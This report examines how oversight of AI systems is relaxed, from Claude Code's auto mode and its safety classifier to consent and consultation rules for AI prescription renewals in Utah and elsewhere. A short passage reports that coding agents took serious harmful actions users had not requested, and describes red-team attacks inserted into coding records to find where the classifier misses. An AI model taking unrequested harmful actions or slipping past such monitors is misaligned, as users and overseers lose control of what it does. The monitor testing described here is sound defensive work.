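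Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the change was made because users had been approving 97% of requests and starting a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks off. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic tested how people respond to a dangerous one.

In a coding study, 1,053 paid testers worked without knowing what was being measured. At some point in each session, one approval request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen at least 50 earlier requests. This decline is the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues warned about.

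According to the published figures, a second check by these testers would also have added little. They caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Both missed the other 110 dangerous commands.

Programmers may be more careful with their own work than these testers were in an artificial project. Anthropic also sells the product, and it reports that auto mode users at its team and business customers submit about 25% more code changes. It did not publish how often the classifier blocks harmless commands (*f* in the earlier calculation). But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that these caveats seem unlikely to reverse the result for clearly dangerous commands.

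The evidence from real work is less convincing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and some of that improvement came on attacks the company had never seen. The test attacks were deliberately difficult, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

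Auto mode has a small built-in rollback. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the user has to approve actions manually again. The trigger is clear, but it returns control to a user who may catch few dangerous commands. The user might pay more attention after something has gone wrong, though the experiment did not test this.

People may be better placed to review an agent's plan than its individual requests for permission. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented to them, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of these rejections were probably matters of taste, so they do not prove that people catch more mistakes by reviewing plans. But a programmer can judge a plan as a whole, and there are fewer plans than permission requests to review. At Adobe and Nuro, which use auto mode, the agent works alone for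 hours and engineers then review the finished code.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. The published figures cover only Claude Code. A check that detects dangerous coding commands may be less reliable when screening an email to a client, so the wider rollout needs separate evidence.

Some programmers no longer take part in a coding agent's individual steps. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examined 50 published designs for "loops", instructions that make an agent repeat a task until some check passes. Of these, 35 relied mainly on a fixed test or rule, and only one on a human checkpoint. For example, an agent might keep changing a program until all the program's tests pass, or until the agent reports that it is stuck.

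This works for code because a test can run in seconds and give the same result each time. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an award in a dispute over a leaning wall is fair. When no fixed check exists, a designer can ask another model to judge the result. Eleven of the 50 loops mainly do this, but Macedo warns against treating the model's opinion as a test. The collection shows how people design loops but doesn't measure how often the loops succeed, and many of the loops still need a person to start them.

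### How engineers expect to relax review

The 18 practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* in March and April 2026 described several ways of deciding when to trust a system. An engineering lead at a retail bank said the model mostly makes suggestions, which a human user approves. The bank's policy keeps people in the loop, so they would stay there even if results improved, unless the policy changed.

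A consultant who builds underwater vehicles for energy companies expects a gradual handover of control. His customers imagine an operator who presses one button to wake the vehicle and another to send it on a mission. He breaks that vision into about 250 parts and tests each, because he thinks trust has to come "step by step". He gives one of the clearest descriptions of a planned handover outside medicine, though it concerns a vehicle rather than a chatbot.

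He also described colleagues who extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. During a trial, the $5 million vehicle strayed off course after the third obstacle and set off its own kill switch. They were lucky that this happened in a controlled environment. He concluded that the engineers had been wrong to skip the tests, not that the vehicle should never have more autonomy.

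Testing alone cannot always supply the evidence. A software architect working on driver assistance told the researchers that his target was no more than one failure in 100 million hours. By the earlier rule that *n* clean cases put the plausible rate below 3/*n*, he would need 300 million hours without a failure to support that claim, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car. He therefore plans how to collect evidence over the next four or five software releases, which is more practical, though hours driven with one release are weaker evidence about the next. He also said that, except for very limited uses, "we don't have trustworthiness at all".

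Other deployments rely on seeing results quickly. A developer of crew-planning software for airlines finds AI most valuable for repairing disrupted schedules, because he learns within seconds whether a solution worked, compared with weeks for monthly planning. Feedback is also slow when prescriptions are reviewed retrospectively.

The study deliberately chose senior people from varied industries, so it cannot show how common any of these views are. It argues that an organisation's testing, containment and human oversight should match the authority it gives the system, and rejects the idea that every organisation should progress towards more autonomy.

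### Five deployments compared

| | What the system does | Who checks, and when | What is public | Where control is moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction arbitration | Summarises the case and drafts the award | The parties comment on summaries, and an arbitrator approves the award before it takes effect | Claimed savings, but no error or agreement rates | The arbitrator stays, while the association plans to add more kinds of dispute |
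| Retail bank | Suggests solutions | The user, before acting on them | One anonymous interview | Bank policy keeps the user in place |
| Claude Code | Writes and runs code | An automated check before each action, by default on most paid plans | Data on users' habits, the company's own tests and some outside tests | Towards the system |
| Published coding loops | Repeat a task until a check passes | Mostly fixed tests and rules, after each attempt | The designs, but no success rates | Towards the system |
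| Underwater vehicle | Steers itself through a mission | Engineers, before each increase in autonomy, with a kill switch during the mission | One failed trial, described anonymously | Towards the system, until the trial failed |

The coding agents gained control partly through habit. Each user who switched off approvals probably made a sensible choice for the task at hand, but nobody had to show that the agent was reliable enough to justify it. Anthropic ran a planned test before it changed the default for everyone, which is closer to a gate. But the test's standard was whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests. Since the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, a check that caught 20% would have passed that part of the test. Auto mode far exceeded this low standard, but another deployer could use the same comparison to justify a poor system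 if its human reviewers were even worse.

A better gate would also set a limit on serious errors that is independent of human performance. The testing rule for the consultant's underwater vehicles comes closer to this, because each increase in autonomy is supposed to require another round of tests. His colleagues' failed trial shows that such a rule is useful only if somebody enforces it.

Programmers can also undo much of what an agent does, and can usually restore the previous version of a file it spoils. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool uses by business customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and the sample overrepresents tasks with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file. Sending a confidential document to a stranger takes one step and cannot be undone. Auto mode rightly directs its checks at such actions, and Anthropic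 still recommends that users themselves review an agent's high-stakes changes to systems already in use.

An arbitration award is much harder to take back. Once the arbitrator signs it, the parties have ten business days to request corrections, but she can fix only clerical, typographical or calculation errors, not reconsider whether the wall was crooked. A court can then turn the award into an enforceable judgment. Reading the draft carefully before signing therefore helps these two parties, at least, more than any audit afterwards. The rules also let parties choose a non-binding award in advance, and starting with those awards would be safer if the association ever wanted to test lighter review.

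Outsiders know most about Claude Code, largely because Anthropic chose to publish its data and pay for outside tests. They still cannot inspect the sessions themselves, and Anthropic decides which figures to release. There is a good reason for secrecy in arbitration, since the parties may have chosen it partly for privacy. But without naming anyone, the association could publish the share of draft awards that arbitrators changed and how many of those changes altered the winner or the amount.

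## What must affected people be told, and when must they consent?

People should at least know when a language model helps decide their case. A patient who agreed to a system because a physician checks its work should also be able to choose again before the checking stops. Existing rules rarely require that much, and a California law doesn't even require notice if a licensed provider has read the model's message to the patient.

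Notice, consent, refusal and explanation are easy to confuse. A clinic gives notice when it tells a patient that a model will handle her blood-pressure prescription renewal. It asks for consent when it will not go ahead until she agrees. A right to refuse lets her turn the model down and still get her tablets. A clinic can offer that right without asking for consent, by using the model for everyone who does not object. An explanation comes after the decision. If the model rejects her request because it treated an old potassium result as new, an explanation lets her point out the mistake, which notice alone would not.

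The phrase "consent for medical AI" causes further confusion. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, find that it covers three issues: consent to the treatment, whether the AI's role matters to that decision, and the lawful use of personal data. A patient may have agreed to take tablets three years ago and signed a privacy form last spring, but neither agreement covers a model deciding whether she should keep taking them.

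American patients have few firm rights to be told about the use of AI in their care. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that there is little case law and that informed consent doctrine does not necessarily require physicians to disclose AI in most cases. Clinicians may have to explain a treatment, but a researcher named Hurley told the reporter Stacey Kusterbeck that nobody has yet determined how far this duty extends to an AI's part in it.

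### What makes consent valid

Consent requires relevant information, understanding, freedom to refuse, and an alternative the person can actually use. All four are harder to secure when physicians are scarce or cost much more than the AI.

On information, Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, recommends telling patients six things:

- that the organisation is using an AI tool
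- what the tool does
- the basics of how it works, including the clinician's role
- why the organisation believes it improves care
- how the organisation monitors its performance, including for subgroups of patients
- any choice the patient has about its use

Of the items on the list, the clinician's role is the most likely to change during a staged handover. Adding a seventh item, how often the tool is wrong, would make the list more useful. A small rural clinic may have too few cases to estimate this for its own patients, so the patients with the fewest alternatives may also get the least information.

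Patients may not understand the information they are given. Koliou and colleagues cite a review in which 11 of 13 interactive digital tools improved patients' comprehension, as did all three interventions that tested patients or had them explain the information back. Simplifying the wording is less reliable. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a language model made the consent text shorter and easier to read, but reviewers rated its descriptions of risk lower. A clinic could check understanding by asking patients whether a physician will read their renewal before the pharmacy gets it. If many answer wrongly, the notice isn't working, even if it is short.

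The forms patients sign on arrival often give them no real freedom to refuse. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes this as "front-door consent", where a patient can accept the terms or go without care at that clinic. A patient who is running low on medication is likely to accept almost any terms.

According to Doctronic's proposal, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and some have no providers at all. The shortage is a good reason to offer AI renewals there, but it also means that a patient who declines may have nowhere else to go.

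A lack of good alternatives does not always invalidate consent. A patient with appendicitis can validly consent to surgery even though the alternative is terrible, because the surgeon did not cause the appendicitis. A clinic has a weaker claim to valid consent if it removed the alternatives itself, for instance by dismissing the physicians who used to handle prescription renewals. It can't then treat a patient's agreement to use the software as evidence that she prefers it.

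Price can have the same effect. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit. If an AI renewal costs $5, a patient who can't afford $39 has only one option, even if she signs a consent form. Doctronic says in its proposal that patients who want human judgement can get it "without barriers", but doesn't say what it will cost them. Until a clinic charges the same for both, it should be careful about citing high uptake of AI renewals as a sign that patients approve of them.

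### Koko's disputed notice

The best-known dispute over notice involved a service in which a person approved every message. Koko runs a free online network where people ask for emotional support and other users reply. In October 2022 it let those helpers draft replies with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. A helper could edit, send or reject each draft. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test involved about 4,000 people and produced some 30,000 messages. Koko ended the test after a few days.

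In January 2023 Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that recipients in the test had rated AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times had halved. He added that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* quotes the medical ethicist Art Caplan, who said that "if you want to set back the use of AI in mental health", this was the way to start.

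Morris replied that readers had misunderstood him. He told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He said Koko had explained the feature when users joined, and that each AI-assisted message carried a note that the helper had written it "in collaboration with Koko Bot". But Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports, citing New Scientist, that users did not appear to have received any warning up front. Morris also called the feature "opt-in", but the article does not make clear whether the person in distress or the helper made that choice.

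Even if Morris's account is right, the notice was poor. According to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, Kokobot was also the name of the peer-support service. A user could easily have taken "in collaboration with Koko Bot" to mean that the message came through the usual service, not that a language model had drafted it.

Koko neither needed nor received approval from an institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people before it begins. Morris later said that whether such work should have that approval was an important question, and Koko's clinical advisory board planned to discuss it. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told Gizmodo that anyone using technology outside the standard of care should "overly disclose" it. That is sensible advice for emotional support, because the person receiving it may care as much about who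 is replying as about what the reply says, and a helper who approves each draft cannot decide that for them.

### When to tell and when to ask

A hospital cannot usefully discuss every piece of software with every patient. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) introduces a method, published in JAMA by Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu, for choosing which tools to discuss. They noted that hospitals do not usually discuss older aids, such as automatic electrocardiogram readers, with patients. But in recent surveys, 63% of American adults said it was very true that they would want to know about AI in their care, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on it.

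Mello and colleagues consider the risk of physical harm and how much patients could do with the information, such as opting out or watching for mistakes. The risk depends on the tool, the chance that an error gets past the reviewer, and the severity of the result. If both the risk and the patient's ability to act are high, the organisation should ask for consent. If only one is high, it should give notice, and if both are low, it need do neither. They recommend notice for emails drafted by a model, because a patient who knows about the model may be more likely to question something odd.

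The framework covers only tools with human oversight, because autonomous ones were rare, but its logic suggests what should happen in a handover. During prospective review, a physician catches some errors in blood-pressure renewals before they reach the patient, so the remaining risk may be low. The patient can opt out, so she should at least get notice. When the physician stops reading renewals beforehand, more errors reach the patient and the risk rises. The same tool can therefore go from requiring notice to requiring consent, even if the software hasn't changed. Rose, a co-author of another framework, told Kusterbeck, "The riskier the AI, the more we want to involve patients".

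*Consent All the Way Down*, a Stanford Law School commentary on the framework, objects that the framework relies on reviewers to catch errors, even though Mello and colleagues themselves list reasons why reviewers may miss them, including automation bias. This is a serious problem because a hospital that overestimates its reviewers will put too many tools in the category that needs no disclosure. The hospital could reduce the problem by measuring how often reviewers catch errors, for instance by planting some, and classifying tools on that basis instead of assuming that review works. But many hospitals could not do this soon. The commentary cites a 2025 survey in which only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks.

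The commentary also calls it inconsistent to worry about overloading patients with information and then rely on them to catch mistakes, but this objection is less convincing. A daughter who reads an AI-written nursing note may not recognise a wrong dose, but she will probably notice if it says her mother lives alone when she doesn't. She can correct this kind of error without medical training, as long as she knows there is a reason to look.

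The commentary proposes shifting the job of evaluating AI from patients to a competent intermediary acting for them, but notes that no such body exists in healthcare yet. Utah's AI office does some of this work, but its stated objectives include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, and a patient might want a representative whose only objective is protecting the public.

Consent also cannot make up for a tool that has not passed its tests. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises an argument by Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London that hospitals should first establish that a tool is safe, effective and equitable, and only then decide which uses need consent. A patient deciding whether to let software renew her prescription can't tell from a consent form whether it overlooks kidney disease.

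### How disclosure changes satisfaction and trust

Telling people that AI was used usually makes them a little less satisfied or trusting. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. Each participant read replies to imaginary patient messages, including a routine refill request. The researchers varied the actual author and the named author separately, so some participants read a model's text under a clinician's name.

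Participants preferred the model's text by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. But labeling the author as AI rather than human lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points, regardless of who had written the text; 78% were satisfied when the label named AI and 82% when it named a human. Replies with no label did about as well as those with a human label, which suggests that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, a clinic that doesn't disclose its use of AI benefits from patients' false assumption that a human wrote the reply.

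When patients ranked five wordings, a third of them chose the most popular one, which said that Dr. T. had written the message "with the support of automated tools". That wording overstates her role if the model wrote the text and she changed two words, and it is false once she no longer reads the message at all.

Other experiments also found a loss of trust. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the physician's description mentioned any use of AI, even for administration. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* reports that trust was highest when the doctor explicitly rejected AI.

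But trust also depends on how the physician uses the AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine eye examinations. In the first of two experiments, trust in the decision averaged 5.00 out of 7 when the AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only highlighted features of the image. In the second, this gap disappeared if the physician had first assessed the image alone. Participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the physician, and the trials of automation bias suggest that this fear is reasonable.

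These studies used imaginary consultations, so they cannot show whether a real patient would skip her tablets after learning about the AI. In the German experiments, the type of AI support made no clear difference to people's willingness to follow the advice. The studies also kept a clinician involved, and people may react more strongly to the later stages of a handover, when no clinician is involved. In a British experiment that Koliou and colleagues describe, 87.6% of participants considered consent valid after an AI-supported conversation, but only 59.5% were satisfied with it. Satisfaction exceeded 93% when the researchers attributed the same conversation to a doctor.

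Mello and colleagues point out that disclosure may lead some patients to turn down AI-supported care that is better than the alternative. A clinic can respond by giving them evidence that it is better. If the clinic hides the AI instead, it keeps patients' trust partly because they are mistaken about their care, and they may lose much more of that trust if they find out later, as happened with Koko.

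### Utah, California and the European Union

Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to tell patients four things before the system discusses their renewals: the company's name and contact details, that they are dealing with generative AI, exactly how the company will use and share their data, and how to complain to the state. Patients must acknowledge the notice before continuing. Doctronic's proposal also says patients will consent to take part, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says they can ask for a physician without giving a reason.

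These are good terms, but the four items do not include the pilot's current phase or whether a physician will read the renewal before it goes out. The same notice would be accurate in all three phases. Every prescription also carries a licensed physician's name, so a patient in phase three could reasonably but wrongly assume that the physician had looked at her case.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

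The exemption sensibly gives clinics a reason to have a physician read each draft, and a physician who reads a draft carefully before sending it has made it her own. But the law sets no minimum time or standard for the review. A physician who approves four hundred drafts in a morning can remove the notice from all of them, and the patients then have no prompt to look for whatever she missed. It seems better to tell patients about AI-drafted emails even though clinicians review them, as Mello and colleagues propose.

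Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 26(11), which does not apply yet, will require deployers of certain high-risk systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them, even if a human reviews those decisions. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

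Both articles cover systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that decide on public benefits or assist judges. Medical devices generally count as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a system that renews blood-pressure prescriptions would probably fall outside both articles. Under the Act, a European patient might therefore have a clearer right to an explanation when refused a housing benefit than when refused a prescription.

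| | Who must learn about the AI | Does human review remove the duty? | Right to refuse the AI | Right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's agreement | Anyone requesting a renewal | No | Yes, by asking for a physician | None stated |
| AB 3030 | Patients who receive AI-generated clinical messages | Yes, if the reviewer is licensed or certified | No, but the message must say how to reach a person | No |
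| AI Act, Article 50 | People who interact directly with an AI system | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | People subject to decisions involving listed high-risk systems | No | No | Yes, for some harmful decisions |

A clinic should base its explanations on the system's log rather than the model's own account of its reasons, which may be untrue. Doctronic logs every decision point, but its AI is exempt from the duty to give patients a medical record, so a patient may find it hard to learn what the log contains.

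### Asking again when review is reduced

Consent covers the arrangement that the clinic described. If a patient agreed to AI renewals because a physician would read each one first, her consent does not extend to a stage in which the physician reads them afterwards. If the clinic asks on the first day for consent to all the planned stages, the patient would be agreeing to a risk that the clinic can't yet describe, because nobody knows how often the physicians will disagree with the system. A staged handover is a transitional use of AI, and Koliou and colleagues note that such uses, like experimental ones, may call for more detailed disclosure.

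An invented clinic with the same results as Utah's pilot might write to the patient with eight tablets left:

> Until now, a physician has read each of your renewals before we sent it to the pharmacy. Our software can now send renewals of your blood-pressure tablets by itself, and a physician will read them within two days. During the first stage, physicians wanted more information in about 9 of every 100 cases where the software recommended a renewal. We do not yet know how often sending those renewals would have caused harm. Please tell us if you are or might be pregnant, or if you have had kidney problems. You can choose to have a physician keep reading your renewals before we send them. This costs the same and usually takes one working day. If you do not reply, a physician will keep reading them first.

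The letter starts with what has changed, so a patient who reads only two sentences still learns the main point. It gives the 9% of cases in which the first physician wanted more information, rather than the 3% that remained after a second opinion, because no physician will ask for that information before the next renewal goes out. It also includes questions about the dangers the software is most likely to miss, which gives the patient something useful to do.

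The last sentence would cost the clinic the most. If a fifth of patients at a clinic with 10,000 renewals a month chose a physician or did not reply, physicians would spend about 67 hours a month reading 2,000 renewals first. That reduces the savings, but it also keeps physicians on staff whom the clinic would need in a rollback. The clinic should not treat these patients as a fair comparison group, because people who decline the software may be sicker or more cautious than the rest.

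Monthly sampling would require a third letter, which would be harder to write honestly. If physicians audit 5 to 10% of renewals at random, a patient with four renewals a year has only about a 19 to 34% chance that a physician will read any of them. "Physicians regularly review our system" would be true but would mislead most patients.

Utah's newer rules complicate the timing because each medication group advances through the phases separately. If a patient takes lisinopril for blood pressure and omeprazole for acid reflux, a physician could check one renewal beforehand and not the other. The clinic would need to tell her which applies to each drug. Doctronic must already show its notice whenever she requests a renewal, so adding a line about the drug's current phase would take very little extra work.

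A clinic should ask patients for consent again when staff take a smaller role or the known risk rises, and notify them of smaller changes. If it asks after every software update, patients will learn to click through the requests. It doesn't need consent to return to closer review, but it should tell patients about any delay.

Review can also shrink without a planned change, for instance if therapists become too busy to check a model's drafts, as Stade and colleagues fear. If a service had promised its patients that a therapist would review the drafts, their consent would not cover unreviewed ones, and the service would have to notice that review had stopped before it could tell them.

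### People who never chose the system

Many affected people never use the system. A welfare claimant may deal only with an official, while a model summarises her file and recommends refusing her claim. Her consent would mean little if saying no meant waiting two more months for rent money. The agency needs a legal basis for using the model that does not depend on her consent, and she needs notice, an explanation, and a person who can correct the decision. An explanation of how the scheme had calculated the debt would have helped recipients of Australia's Robodebt notices more than a request for consent.

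The claimant never interacts with the model, so Article 50 would not help her. Article 26(11) would, because it also covers systems that only assist with a decision. But the Act exempts some listed systems that do narrow or preparatory work, and an agency might argue that a summary is preparatory. That argument would be weak if the official relies on the summary instead of reading the file.

A tenant can't have a veto over the landlord's lawyer using a language model to draft an eviction claim, because either side could then obstruct the other's work. The tenant is still at risk if the draft cites a case that does not exist, but the lawyer's duty to check citations protects the tenant better than a consent form would. The tenant would have no right to notice under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk systems covers those that assist judges or do similar work in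 alternative dispute resolution, but not a lawyer's ordinary drafting tool.

People can consent when a model helps to decide their dispute. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator can be used only if both sides agree, and two construction companies may be able to agree freely. If the association extends the service to consumer disputes, as it expects to, a customer might have agreed only by accepting the terms of a phone contract two years earlier. The company should ask her again once there is a dispute, when she knows what she could lose, and offer a human arbitrator at the same price.

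In therapy, it can be impossible even to notify people that a model is handling their information. A patient may tell a chatbot about her husband's drinking, and the model may include it in a summary for her therapist. The service can't notify the husband or ask his permission without revealing that his wife is in therapy and what she said. It can limit what it stores about him and keep his details out of training data. It can also consult patients' families as a group before the launch, without identifying individuals.

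## Who should be consulted before control is handed over?

A deployer should consult the people its system could harm and the professionals who will supervise it, early enough for their answers to change the plan. Utah consulted medical experts it had chosen before letting an AI system renew prescriptions, but it did not consult the board that advises it on licensing physicians. The board now sees proposals in advance, but patients still have no formal part in the state's review.

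Asking patients for consent cannot replace consulting them, because consent only lets them accept or refuse an arrangement that somebody else has designed. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 renewal requests, raising the confidence threshold from 80 to 90 cut the number of wrong automated renewals from 15 to seven but increased the number of patients waiting for a physician from 100 to 300. A patient who is about to run out of tablets may prefer the lower threshold, while one with kidney disease may prefer the higher. Statistics can describe this trade-off, but somebody still has to choose a single threshold for all patients.

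People whom a deployer excludes are also never asked for consent. Nolla Health's acne system turns away anyone under 18, so minors can't accept or refuse it. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical advisor, hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Teenagers and their parents may have views on whether a 13-year-old should get a prescription this way, and they should be asked before the company changes the limit.

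### The board that found out afterwards

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the service more than ten weeks later. Members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of it from the news. They could not easily have found out sooner, because the agreement committed the office to classify Doctronic's application as a protected record.

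When the office's director, Zach Boyd, came to the board's March meeting, several members objected that the company was renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Boyd told them that physicians could not opt out of the programme because the choice belonged to the patient. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, later summed up the state's message as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it" in the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions* (2026).

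On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the office a letter signed by eight physicians and three physician assistants. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to reconsider the dose and check for side effects and new interactions. Patients who keep refilling without this review, it argued, may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before launch, and strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately until the two sides had talked.

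The state refused the next day, mainly because a physician still approved every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) also answers the complaint about consultation, stating that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the office had adopted many of the changes they suggested. The department described the board's role as advisory and objected in a footnote that the members should have agreed on their letter in a public meeting.

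If medical professionals did review the plan, the two sides mainly disagreed about who should choose the reviewers. An office that chooses its own reviewers can pick people who broadly favour the plan. KUER points out that the state's letter did not give the reviewers' overall conclusions, so outsiders could not tell whether they had supported the launch or merely improved a plan they disliked. In June, James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, said the work had started from "how do we do this" when the first question should have been whether to do it at all.

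JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reads the agreement as requiring that the medical board receive Doctronic's performance benchmarks. If that is right, the board was due to get the results of a programme that nobody had consulted it about.

### From protest to working group

The board dealt with the procedural objection on 21 May by voting unanimously in a public meeting to ratify its letter (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). At the same meeting, Boyd described changes his office had made since the board raised its concerns, and the members voted for a joint meeting on how to regulate such pilots.

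That meeting took place on 18 June. The Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) went online only the day before, which left the public little time to prepare. According to the minutes of the Utah Medical Board, members heard from the Federation of State Medical Boards, several academic researchers and the Utah Medical Association, then discussed whether to set up a working group.

The board did set up a review group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it meets regularly with the group to discuss proposals, and that companies must revise their plans in response to what the group and the other reviewers find. The group will have plenty to do, since the State of Utah, in its slides, asks the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. The full board normally meets about every two months.

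HealthDay (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the board before getting approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. This is a bigger concession than an invitation to comment, because the physician can see how the system treats actual patients. It would be bigger if the physician could also block the move to lighter review. The board cannot refuse to sign the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), because the only parties are the office, the licensing division, Nolla's parent company and its subsidiary.

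### Did anyone ask the patients?

The office describes four steps for vetting a clinical proposal, none of which involves patients: its own first review, a review by outside clinicians and advisers, discussion with the medical board's working group, and revisions. The state's partial list of advisers names 12 people, including clinicians, researchers, a state legislator and an investor, but identifies none of them as a patient representative. The head of Utah's rural health association probably comes closest. The June minutes list no patient group among the guests.

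Patients can complain to the office or email it, and the office says their experiences inform its audits. But patients can report an experience only after the system has treated them, and by then the office has already approved the drug list and the terms for moving between phases.

Treating the medical board as a substitute for patients would be a mistake. Physicians know far more than most patients about what can go wrong with a blood thinner, but they have a professional interest in who may prescribe. A patient with no doctor may worry less about a hurried renewal than about getting no renewal at all. Neither of the board's two public members signed the April letter. They explained why in May, but the minutes omit their reasons. Two people are too few to show what the public thinks, but their decision not to sign suggests that laypeople and clinicians may see the programme differently.

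Some laypeople took the board's side. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organisation that claims more than a million members and supporters, backed the call for suspension in May. In July, it published a letter in which 11 organisations urged the national federation to have state boards oppose AI renewals until someone had reviewed their legality and safety. National campaigners can raise issues that a patient might not think of, but they can't tell the office how people in a Utah county without a physician would weigh a shorter wait against a higher risk.

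### What the law already requires

European law requires little consultation, but its rule on notifying workers could be useful in a staged handover. Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If a clinic used AI to rate how quickly its physicians reviewed drafts, it would have to tell them first. The article would not require the clinic to ask their opinion, though national law on works councils may require more.

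Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, as well as companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The deployer then sends the results to a supervisory authority.

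The deployer must also update the assessment when any of these elements changes. Human oversight is one of them, so a welfare office that stopped having an official approve each refusal would have to revise its assessment. Article 27 is therefore one of the few rules under which a handover would itself trigger a duty. But the recital that explains the article says only that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, and a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Neither article applies yet, and most medical devices would fall outside Article 27 even when it does.

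In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the White House Office of Management and Budget tells US federal agencies to seek and take account of feedback from end users and the public on high-impact AI. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A veterans' hospital would have to follow the memorandum, but a private clinic or a state office in Utah would not.

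Agencies have a lot of freedom in how they consult people. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced specifically named affected communities and told agencies not to use a system if the feedback led them to conclude that it would do more harm than good. Consultation could therefore keep a system from being used, which matters more than whether an agency holds a hearing or sends out a survey.

### Consulting a community when patients cannot consent

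Emergency medicine has a more demanding model. A person whose heart has stopped cannot agree to join a trial, and there may be no time to find a relative. A US regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, lets researchers enrol such patients without consent, provided they follow a set procedure:

1. An institutional review board, together with a physician who has no other part in the trial, confirms that the condition is life-threatening, that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, that consent is not feasible, and that patients could benefit directly.
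2. The researchers consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which its patients will come.
3. They publish their plans, with the risks and expected benefits, before they start.
4. An independent committee monitors the data during the trial.
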